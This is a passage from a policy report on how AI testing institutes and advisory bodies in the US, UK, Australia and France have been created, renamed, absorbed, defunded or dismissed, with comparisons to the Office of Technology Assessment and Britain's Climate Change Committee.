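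No Senate bill matching H.R. 9363 has gained similar attention. The closest equivalent is a set of principles from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who sponsored the 2024 Senate bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that the principles include a federal role in testing. AIP's tracker lists no action on H.R. 9363 since the committee vote in June. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

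### British promises

The British government promised its institute a firmer legal position but has not delivered it. Soon after Labour took office in July 2024, Kyle told technology executives that a coming AI bill would focus on large language models and turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", eWeek reports. That change could have stopped ministers from renaming the institute by announcement, but Kyle did so before any bill appeared.

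In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle moved to another ministry that September. A year later the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

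Ministers have some reason to hesitate to legislate. The institute has worked well without a statute, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2026 a minister praised it in the Commons as one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. A law might also fix a definition of dangerous AI that soon became outdated. The American draft deals with this by letting the centre's director define which systems count as frontier systems and update the definition later. British legislation could do the same, so this risk is not a strong argument against codification.

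### The Office of Technology Assessment kept its statute and lost its budget

The Office of Technology Assessment had a better legal basis than any AI testing institute has today. Congress created it in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it and appointed its director for a six-year term. By 1995 it had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million, which, adjusted for inflation, is more than four times what the US centre receives. It published roughly 750 reports and papers in all, on subjects from missile defence to medical technology.

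Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending before asking other parts of government to accept cuts. Critics of the office argued that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. They also argued that Congress's research and audit services and the National Academies could do the same work. Some conservatives thought the office leaned to the left, partly because it had published sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

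The office had defenders in both parties, and the New York Republican Amo Houghton led the effort in the House to save it. Its defenders argued that none of the other organisations had technical staff who answered directly to Congress, and that the office had paid for itself by finding waste in federal programmes. The House voted to fund a smaller version with money from the Library of Congress, but the Senate refused. The final spending law paid only for closing the office, which shut in September 1995.

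Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law, without staff or money. Congress needed only to fund it again to revive it, and in 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million, but the final spending law did not include the money. By then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had set up a larger science and technology team that did some of the same work.

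A statutory body continues unless a majority votes to repeal its law, but if it depends on annual appropriations, it runs out of money unless a majority votes to renew them. Opponents of the office took the easier route and stopped its funding. Its history is weaker evidence of how well a statute protects a body from a president, because the office belonged to Congress, which both wrote the statute and withdrew the money. A president who wanted to close an AI centre codified in statute would need Congress to repeal the law or the appropriations committees to cooperate.

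### The Climate Change Committee survived changes of government

Britain's Climate Change Committee, a panel of experts with a small staff, has been much more durable. The Climate Change Act 2008 created it under a Labour government, and it has survived the coalition of 2010, the Conservative governments that followed and Labour's return in 2024. Like the AI testing institutes, it has no power to give orders.

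The committee's protection comes largely from the duties the act places on ministers. The government must set legal limits on the country's emissions for successive five-year periods, and must get the committee's advice first. If ministers choose a limit other than the one it recommends, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply by 15 October.

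In 2011, ministers disagreed about the limit the committee had proposed for the mid-2020s and accepted it only on condition of a review. Under the act, they could lower a limit already set only if circumstances had changed significantly, and they had to consult the committee again. The committee advised against any change, and in 2014 the government left the limit as it was.

The Sustainable Development Commission, another environmental adviser under the same coalition, had no statutory basis. Ministers announced in July 2010 that they would withdraw its funding, and it closed the following March. The comparison suggests that statutes protect bodies, but the body created by the Climate Change Act might have survived without a statute, since hardly any MPs had voted against the Act. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies in the US were about half as likely to end has the same weakness, because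 legislatures are more likely to write popular bodies into law.

The act did not keep the committee fully staffed. After its chair, Lord Deben, left in June 2023, an interim chair led it for about two years before ministers appointed a permanent successor. The committee kept publishing its annual reports during that time because the law required them. H.R. 9363 would not similarly require the American centre to publish its test results, or require anyone to reply to them.

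The committee's main protection now depends on future elections. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. A government with a majority could do that with a single Act of Parliament, but it would have to defend the repeal in both Houses.

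## How advisory councils lapse or are dismissed

Advisory councils end in three main ways. Some close after delivering what their founders asked for, some lapse because nobody renews them, and others end when officials dismiss the members before their terms are over. Cancelling a promised council before it meets has much the same effect as dismissal.

The damage from ending a council depends largely on whether the government had already used its advice. The three councils below that completed a fixed task all influenced later laws or institutions, while the two that officials dismissed or cancelled had produced little or nothing.

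| Council | Active | How it ended | What came of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | 2018–2021 | Completion | Congress wrote many recommendations into law |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | 2018–2020 | Completion | Influenced the AI Act |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | 2023–2024 | Completion | Governments created two of the bodies it proposed |
| UK AI Council | 2019–2023 | Lapse | Ministers acted on some of it |
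| US National AI Advisory Committee | Since 2022 | Still exists in law, but apparently inactive | Little sign of use since 2025 |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | 2024–2025 | Dismissal, then abolition | One voluntary framework |
| Australia's permanent AI advisory body | Never met | Cancellation | None given |

### Councils that finish a fixed task

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI in defence and intelligence. Its 15 members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission dissolved on schedule in October 2021. By then it had produced five reports, and more than 19 of its recommendations were in the defence act for fiscal 2021, according to Executive Gov (2021).

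The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) timed its work to fit the defence act that Congress passes every year. It delivered recommendations "on a continuous basis" instead of saving them for a final report. Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who had led the effort to set up the commission, were the two senior members of the House subcommittee responsible for military technology. MeriTalk reported that Stefanik promised to put many of the final recommendations into the next defence act as well.

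Follow-up could continue without the commission. The fiscal 2022 defence act requires the defence secretary to brief Congress at least once a year on progress with the recommendations and the funding for each activity, according to a summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) reported that a new think tank also took up the commission's research.

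The commission's influence does not prove that its advice was good. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) recounts that the commission urged the Pentagon to build a platform on the services of approved cloud companies and to buy commercial AI for administrative work. Several commissioners worked for companies that sell both cloud services and AI.

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI began work in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The European Commission wanted ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. The group published the guidelines in April 2019 and 33 recommendations that June. It added a checklist for developers in July 2020, when its mandate ended.

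The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. Companies did not have to follow them, but the Commission drew on them when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the act makes several of them legal duties for high-risk systems. One member of the group, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in 2019 that it had given up its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The AI Act later banned one of those uses, the social scoring of citizens, but it does not apply to another, lethal autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military systems.

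The expert group had no permanent successor for years. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, provides for an advisory forum and a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the EU AI Office formal alerts about risks from general-purpose models, which the expert group could not do.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed the 39 members of his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 and gave them less than a year. They published their final report in September 2024 with seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a global fund and an AI office in the UN secretariat. Three days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to the panel and the dialogue but only asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing. The General Assembly established the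 panel, with 40 experts, and the dialogue in August 2025.

Diplomats had negotiated the compact for months and had seen the body's interim report of December 2023, so the final report probably mattered less than the dates suggest. Still, like the American commission and the EU group, the body had the advantage of advising people who were about to make a decision.

### The two-year rule for American committees

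The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outside experts that advise the US government. It covers more than 1,000 committees, which must generally hold open meetings and announce them 15 days ahead, according to The Fulcrum. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Charters* distinguishes committees required by a president, those required by statute, and "discretionary" committees that an agency chooses to set up.

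The rules on how a committee ends are in section 1013 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, and they work as follows:

1. The agency files a charter. The committee cannot meet or do anything else until then.
2. The committee expires two years after its founding.
3. Before that date, the president or the responsible official can renew it for another two years, and can do so again every two years after that.

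Congress can override the two-year limit by setting a different duration in law. Otherwise, a committee that has existed for decades can end simply because no one renews it. The Commerce Department had a committee on managing the radio spectrum from 2004. In September 2025, President Trump signed an order, The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), that extended named committees until September 2027. According to the spectrum committee's page, NTIA's *CSMAC*, which cites that order, the committee ended on 30 September because it had not been renewed.

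### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress protected the National AI Advisory Committee from this kind of lapse. The committee advises the president on the National AI Initiative, a programme of federal research and coordination. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the commerce secretary to establish the committee and exempts it from the two-year rule, so the secretary doesn't need to renew it.

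(The committee's political origins are often misreported. FedScoop wrote that Trump signed the act behind it in 2020, and the committee's own draft report to him gives the date as 20 December 2019. The act was in fact part of the defence act for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed that, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.)

The committee started in April 2022, and the Commerce Department appointed its first 27 members that year. It was productive at first. Its first annual report listed 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House (NAIAC, 2024), and the committee also made recommendations on government procurement, generative AI and civil rights (NAIAC, 2025). In October 2023 the members called for new institutions to support safer AI systems, and the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute the following month. That fits the advice, but Britain announced its own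 institute at about the same time and many other people were asking for one, so the committee's influence is hard to measure.

After the 2024 election, the members adapted to the new president by drafting a report on near-term steps his administration could take (NAIAC, 2025). In January 2025 they voted for its ten priorities, which included the workforce, education, science, health and small business, and in March they voted on the final version. The report was to go first to NIST and the commerce secretary and then to the White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also covers science and the workforce, but almost any national AI plan would, so the overlap doesn't show that the report influenced it.

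The March vote is the committee's last known decision. Officials have continued to treat it as a live body since then:

- In April 2025 NIST (2025) included it in a call for nominations to its advisory committees.
- In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) counted it among ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. The auditors described what each group was supposed to do, and did not report whether this one was meeting.
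- In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to prepare for renewing the act that created it, as the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) explains.
- In July 2026 the committee's own page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, was still inviting nominations. But it had no meetings scheduled, and anyone who wanted to know who the members were had to email and ask.

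Members serve three-year terms, so the terms of the first 27 would have ended by spring 2025 unless the secretary reappointed them. Without a public list, outsiders cannot tell how many seats are filled. If most are empty, the committee has been hollowed out. The statute prevents it from lapsing but sets no minimum number of members or meetings.

The law requires the advisory committee to report to the president and ten congressional committees at least once every three years. The first report was due by 1 January 2022, before the advisory committee existed. If the March 2025 report counts, the next is not due until March 2028, so the advisory committee could do nothing for almost three years without missing a deadline.

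Meanwhile, the president has turned to other bodies for advice. In March 2026 he named the first members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

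### The UK AI Council

Britain has no equivalent of the two-year rule. The AI Council depended on its members' terms, which lasted up to three years. It ran from 2019 to June 2023, so ministers must have extended or renewed some terms at least once. Tabitha Goldstaub, for example, chaired it throughout. The government said the terms were coming to an end, but it could have chosen to renew them again.

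The government did use the council's advice. The council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 called for a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. In April 2023, according to the AI Council's minutes, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, thanked members for their contribution to the previous month's white paper on AI regulation. The thanks are weak evidence on their own, because ministers have good reason to be polite at such meetings.

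In December 2022 the AI Council urged the government to act quickly to work out what foundation models meant for policy. Ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce four months later, and the council welcomed it in a policy paper. But ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, so the government would probably have acted on foundation models in 2023 without the council's advice.

The AI Council ended in an orderly way. Camrose and the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, both attended its last meeting in June 2023, according to the council's minutes. The UK government invited members to continue as individual advisers to the technology ministry, within a planned wider group of experts. That group had still not been set up four months later, in October, when the minister Paul Scully told MPs that the ministry "will be establishing" it, according to Parallel Parliament.

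Individual advisers only partly replace a council. They can answer officials' questions, but they have no chair, publish no minutes and cannot issue a joint paper that ministers did not ask for, such as the council's December 2022 warning. The loss was modest, because the taskforce and then the UK institute gave the government much more technical expertise than the council had. But neither had the job of representing outside opinion, and the board of the UK data ethics centre, another group of outside experts, ended in September 2023.

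### The Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had the best-known members of any council discussed here. President Biden's executive order on AI called for it, and the department announced 22 members in April 2024. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders and elected officials. The board's job was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and transport.

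The board ended in two steps. First, on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed everyone serving on the department's advisory committees "effective immediately". His memo cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The reporter Eric Geller listed the AI board among those affected, according to *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*. The board still existed after the dismissals but had no members.

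A month later the president ordered his senior advisers to list unnecessary federal committees. DHS then abolished the AI board and seven other committees, effective 7 March. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) states only that this was in the department's best interest. The board was discretionary, so the secretary could close it without asking Congress.

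Officials gave the press a third explanation. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) quotes a statement that one of the eight committees, like the others, had "fulfilled its purpose". For the AI board, the documents support dismissal followed by abolition rather than completion. The board was less than a year old, its task had no end point, and the department had dismissed its members seven weeks earlier for a different reason.

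The dismissals do not show that the administration singled out AI, because the January memo applied to every advisory committee in the department. It also removed the outside members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating a Chinese hack of telecommunications networks, as Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported. Another agency closed a committee that had been studying the responsible use of AI in government for only a few months. By August 2026 the administration had cut more than 100 science-focused committees, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). However, Trump also revoked the order behind the AI board on the same day that Huffman dismissed its members.

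New administrations often replace their predecessors' advisers. Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had also fired members of the department's main advisory council. On 29 January, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a letter of protest to the new secretary, Kristi Noem. Even its writer accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers. The writer objected to dismissing them all with no replacements ready, and called the decision "brash and shortsighted".

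In March Noem renewed the main advisory council, finding it "necessary for public interest", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)*. She abolished the AI board, though she could have refilled it in the same way.

The board's main product was a framework that the department published in November 2024 after consulting the board's members. It recommended voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The framework was only two months old when the members were dismissed, so the board's advice had had little time to be of use, and it is unclear how many companies followed it. Because the framework was voluntary, somebody needed to promote and update it, which the board could have done. Still, the dismissal interrupted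 less work at the AI board than at the Cyber Safety Review Board.

### Australia's planned advisory body

Australia's government scrapped its planned permanent AI advisory body before appointing any members. Ed Husic, then industry minister, had announced the body in 2024, when an interim expert group was already helping with his plan for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that the 2024–25 budget set aside A$21.6 million "to establish and reshape" the new body and the National AI Centre, which were to share the money.

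Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it* describes internal documents covering the next 15 months. By February 2025 the government had chosen 12 nominees from 275 applicants, and Husic had written to ask them for paperwork. They then heard nothing for six months. Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a reshuffle that May. In August an official asked Ayres's office for approval to tell the nominees and unsuccessful applicants that the body would not go ahead.

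The public found out later, when the government confirmed in answer to a written question from the opposition in the Senate that the body "will not proceed". *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* (Hawke, 2025) publicised the answer on 9 December. *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (Evans, 2026) reported the internal history for ABC News in February 2026, so some accounts date the decision to that month, about six months too late. The search for members had cost about A$188,000, according to *Australia Scraps Planned AI Advisory Body After 15-Month Recruitment Process* (BABL AI, 2026).

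The most likely cause is the change of minister. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, argues that Husic drove the guardrails plan and that it "evaporated" when Ayres took over. The government then published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws. A body meant to advise on new rules had less to do once ministers no longer wanted them. Both ministers served in the same Labor government, so this happened without a change of governing party. Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, accused Labor of silencing business in favour of the unions, but documents obtained by journalists suggest a long delay followed by a change of policy.

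Nobody can judge whether the government would have used the cancelled body's advice. In late 2025, Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* announced the nearest substitute, a testing institute whose job is to evaluate AI capabilities and share information about risks. The cancelled body would have given independent advice from business, universities and civil society, including on whether Australia needed new laws.

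## How an ethics centre is absorbed by a ministry

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became an ordinary part of a ministry in four steps. Ministers dropped a promise of legal independence in 2021, let the outside board end in 2023, renamed the centre in 2024 and divided its staff among three teams in 2025. Dropping the promise of independence changed the centre's job the most. Much of the practical work continued throughout, and one of the centre's tools gained official backing after the board had gone. France, by contrast, kept outside members on two similar bodies when it made one permanent and refocused the other on AI.

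### The promise of independence

The chancellor promised money for the centre in the November 2017 budget, and ministers consulted on its design the following June. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) proposed that the centre look for gaps in the rules on data and AI and advise ministers on filling them, while existing regulators would handle any enforcement. Ministers wanted to start the centre quickly and establish it in law later. They called statutory status "critical" to its "long-term capacity, independence and authority".

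More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. Most of those who discussed statutory status supported it, though many thought the centre should have a trial period first. Some businesses complained that the plans put too much weight on ethics. Charities and academics worried that a centre with close links to industry might not be able to challenge unethical practice.

In its response to the consultation, published on 20 November 2018, the government repeated the promise of a statute and added some interim protections. Ministers would answer the centre's main recommendations within six months. The centre would write an annual report for the secretary of state to lay before Parliament. Its other reports would also be public, as would board meetings where practical.

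Even at its most independent, the centre never had full control over its topics. The chair had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state, and the government had chosen the first two subjects, online targeting and bias in algorithms. The staff were also civil servants from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

In the Commons debate that day, Labour's Liam Byrne objected that the centre's independence had no basis in law. The digital minister, Margot James, replied that it would be "totally independent of the Government in due course", once there was parliamentary time for a bill. A former senior official at the centre later said staff had also assumed it would become independent, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

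The bill never came. CDEI's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021) shows that the centre was still waiting for a decision on its legal status in May 2021. That September the minister John Whittingdale told Parliament in a written statement that the centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate". It would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from its ministry.

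Whittingdale gave the centre a new main task, "operationalising government's data and AI policy", which meant turning existing policy into tools and pilot projects. He cited an internal review and public responses to a consultation on data strategy, and argued that organisations needed more active help to use data responsibly. His conclusion about the centre's legal status followed from the new task, since a body that carries out ministers' policy needs less independence from them. But three years earlier, ministers had wanted a body that could tell them where their policy fell short.

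The centre kept its staff, its name and a board. Dunn (2023) wrote in *Edwina Dunn reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* that its early reviews had influenced the government's thinking on bias in algorithms. After 2021 it mainly produced tools, surveys and guidance.

### What ended with the board

Whittingdale's refreshed board first met in October 2021. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* lists 12 members at the meeting, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dunn was interim chair while the ministry looked for a permanent one. When the board closed two years later, it still had an interim chair, Neil Lawrence.

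CDEI's advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, according to the centre's page *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), which officials have since marked as withdrawn. One member told The Record that the board had heard at short notice, around August, that it would end. Subscribers got no email alert when officials changed the board's web page. On 26 September the centre thanked the members in a blog post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). Staff wrote in the introduction that the board's terms had ended, but one departing member, Marion Oswald, wrote in the same post of "the disbanding of the Advisory Board".

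The board's members had joined through the standard process for public appointments, and they published minutes. A pool of experts replaced them, and officials choose both the question and the expert who answers it. A member, speaking anonymously, told The Record that the board's mix of backgrounds had "helped give the CDEI its independence".

The staff stayed and continued their work on assurance, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use sensitive data without exposing it. Oswald hoped the centre would also keep its "distinct identity".

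Ministers seem to have lost interest in the centre more than they objected to its work. By 2023 it had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and the former official said they "weren't invested in what we were doing". Ministers' attention had moved to the Frontier AI Taskforce. The anonymous member contrasted the taskforce's focus on generative AI and long-term security with the centre's work on tools that organisations already used.

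### The new name and the old remit

On 6 February 2024 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Parliament that the centre was becoming the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The table compares the official descriptions of its work.

| | Founding terms, 2018 | Ministerial statement, 2021 | Renaming notice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Study risks and opportunities, set out good practice, "advise on the need for action" | "Operationalising" government policy | "Developing tools and techniques" for responsible adoption of AI |
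| Aim | "The greatest benefit for society and the economy" | "Current government priorities" | The ministry's mission of innovation and economic growth |
| Gaps in regulation | Find them and recommend changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independence | Advice to be "independent, impartial" | Same scrutiny as the rest of the ministry | Not mentioned |

Most of the change had happened by the middle column. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in October 2025 that the remit had not changed with the name, but that the centre's functions "did evolve over time", according to Parallel Parliament. The texts support him on both points. The economic aim was not entirely new in 2024, because the founding terms already required the centre to consider how attractive Britain was to investors.

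The new name removed the word "ethics", and the unit was now officially a directorate, an ordinary division of the ministry. In March 2024 an MP asked whether it would get an advisory board. Julia Lopez, who had attended the old board's first meeting as a minister, answered that it would not, and said the unit already worked with outside experts, including former board members (Parallel Parliament, *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2024).

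The unit continued to publish under its own name. It developed the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance that the ministry released in March 2024, as Slaughter and May reported. It also published a Model for Responsible Innovation, a framework for dealing with ethical risks in projects that use AI or data.

### The break-up of the unit

On 22 January 2025, six months after Labour took office, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced that its teams had moved to three other parts of the ministry:

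- The team for public-sector AI, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies joined the Government Digital Service, which runs shared digital services for the government.
- The assurance team joined the AI Opportunities Unit. The technology secretary had created that unit to track progress on his plan for wider use of AI, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*.
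- The team that surveyed public attitudes joined a group working on digital inclusion, which means helping people who have trouble getting online.

The specialists moved with their work, but they no longer had a shared leader, and the unit's blog closed. The ministry promised that the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel could restore some outside advice, although it would answer to the service whose use of AI it advised on.

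Parliament soon had trouble following the work. Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025) shows Murray repeating the list of destinations on 20 October 2025, with the Government Digital Service first. The next day, asked about staff numbers, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service, Parallel Parliament records. He gave a figure for spring 2024, before the unit was broken up, but none for the teams afterwards. He also gave none for spring 2023, because the centre then belonged to a different ministry. Without those numbers, MPs could not tell whether the government was putting more or less effort into the work.

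In July 2026 the government abolished the ministry itself. The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from the Cabinet Office, while digital transformation and digital inclusion went to a revived Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. The Government Digital Service also moved to the revived department. The transparency and public attitudes teams are therefore probably back in the successor to the ministry that founded the centre, and the assurance team probably moved elsewhere with the AI brief. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the reorganisation for splitting the AI minister's responsibilities between two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service.

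### Whether working inside government helped

Ministers argued that specialists achieve more when they work next to the people who use their advice. Whittingdale wanted the centre to make sure responsible innovation "actually happens". The 2025 announcement promised to put specialists "close to work to drive adoption" of AI. The argument is reasonable, because a ministry can easily ignore an advisory report, but its own staff can influence a policy while colleagues are still drafting it.

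One partial test is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies use to publish information about the algorithmic tools that help them make decisions. The centre's November 2020 review of bias recommended making such disclosure compulsory, but the standard began a year later as a voluntary scheme. In 2023 the anonymous board member told The Record that central government had not adopted it widely, and was "surprised and disappointed" that the government's AI white paper had not promoted it. When ministers announced the centre's new name, they also announced a plan to make the standard compulsory for central government, according to Government Transformation's *The CDEI becomes the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*.

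The centre's best-developed tool became mandatory five months after the board closed. This only partly supports the ministers' case. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025, so the requirement did not quickly produce compliance. The recommendation to make disclosure compulsory also dated from the years when the centre's job included proposing new rules. The unit later helped to carry out that recommendation, but by then its remit no longer included making such proposals.

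Critics of the changes argued that the government needs advisers who are free to disagree with it. Oswald called for "constructive, critical friends". Lawrence disagreed publicly in September 2023, shortly before Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on the dangers of frontier AI. He told The Record that concentrating on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general, was "a misleading framing". The civil servants who remained at the centre could not publicly criticise the prime minister's priorities as Lawrence, a professor, did.

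Neither Lawrence nor the other critics who spoke to The Record identified any advice that officials had suppressed. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, since civil servants' advice to ministers is normally confidential. The larger loss is probably the duty the centre had in 2018 to review the rules on AI and publish recommendations for changing them. None of the three teams that took over its work has inherited that duty.

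### France kept its outside members

In December 2019 the French prime minister set up a pilot committee on digital ethics under the national bioethics committee, the CCNE. The pilot published nine opinions, on subjects including chatbots, driverless cars, facial recognition and generative AI. On 23 May 2024 a prime minister's decree replaced it with a permanent national committee on digital ethics, the CCNEN, according to CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024).

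The CCNEN has a chair and 20 unpaid members, who serve three-year terms, renewable once. It can take up a subject without a request. Ministers proposed only seven of the 20 members, according to the CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). The others came through courts, research bodies, the data protection authority, the rights ombudsman and similar institutions. A minister who disliked the committee's views would therefore struggle to fill it with allies, a protection the British board never had.

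The government appointed the committee's chair, Claude Kirchner, in February 2025 and its members that September, more than 15 months after creating the committee. Kirchner had directed the pilot, as CCNE (2024) notes, which gave the new committee some continuity. In April 2026 it published a joint opinion with the bioethics committee on devices that read or alter brain activity, CCNE et CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026). They numbered it the digital committee's tenth opinion, continuing from the pilot's nine. The two committees recommended banning invasive devices outside medicine and asked the government to consider the subject in its next revision of bioethics law, the kind of advice on new rules that the British centre stopped giving.

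France's other body, the Conseil national du numérique, has advised on digital policy since 2011. A decree of 4 September 2025 renamed it the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, the council for AI and digital affairs. The change also refocused the council, adding AI to its subjects without removing the old ones. Its *Note d'intention* for 2025–2027 covers jobs, education, online child protection, competitiveness and the environment.

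The council is closer to the government than the ethics committee is. It is under the authority of the minister for AI and digital affairs, its permanent staff are based in a business policy directorate, and it sets its annual programme in line with the minister's priorities, according to Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *The AI and Digital Council*. But a majority of its members can decide to take up a topic. Four of the 17 members are members of parliament, and one represents the digital ethics committee. In November 2026 the council's website carried Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher*, a report on generative AI and people's vulnerabilities. An independent commission had delivered the report to the president, according to Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

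Neither French body has a statute, so a later government could change either one by decree. Both have survived one change of government. The decrees that appointed the ethics committee's members and renamed the council date from 4 September 2025, four days before François Bayrou's government lost a confidence vote. The bioethics committee also began by decree, in 1983, and gained a statute in 1994, so the digital committee could do the same.

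The council members' two-year terms end in September 2027, a few months after France elects a new president. The next government could leave the council empty by appointing no one.

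## How a remit is narrowed: the UK institute from safety to security

The UK institute's official remit shrank in February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute and ministers said it would not focus on bias. Its research hardly shrank, though. It had published no blog posts about bias under its old name, and under the new one it published far more on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer restrain an AI system. Its job had changed more in November 2023, when ministers separated safety research from the task of spreading AI through public services.

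### Four names in 22 months

The Foundation Model Taskforce was originally meant to build and use AI as well as make it safe. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave it £100 million to invest in computing infrastructure and in AI for public services, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They wanted "sovereign" capabilities, which Britain would control itself, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The taskforce reported directly to both. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair, and he was still chair in May 2026 after every change of name.

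On 7 September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Donelan said the new name acknowledged "its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), published the same day, described a mission to build a research team that could evaluate such risk, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The taskforce still had to find uses for AI in the public sector. Its civil servants worked under a senior official who reported to the head of Donelan's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

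The taskforce already had close links to the security services 17 months before "security" appeared in its name. Three of the seven members of its new advisory board worked in intelligence or national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the ministry published its functions a week later. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, called it "a more permanent structure" for the taskforce. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reported that the institute took over only the taskforce's safety research, while the work on public-sector uses and British AI capabilities stayed in the ministry as ordinary policy functions. The institute's remit therefore left out two of the three aims that ministers had announced in April. In the UK government's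 *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers also promised to invest in safe AI development for the rest of the decade.

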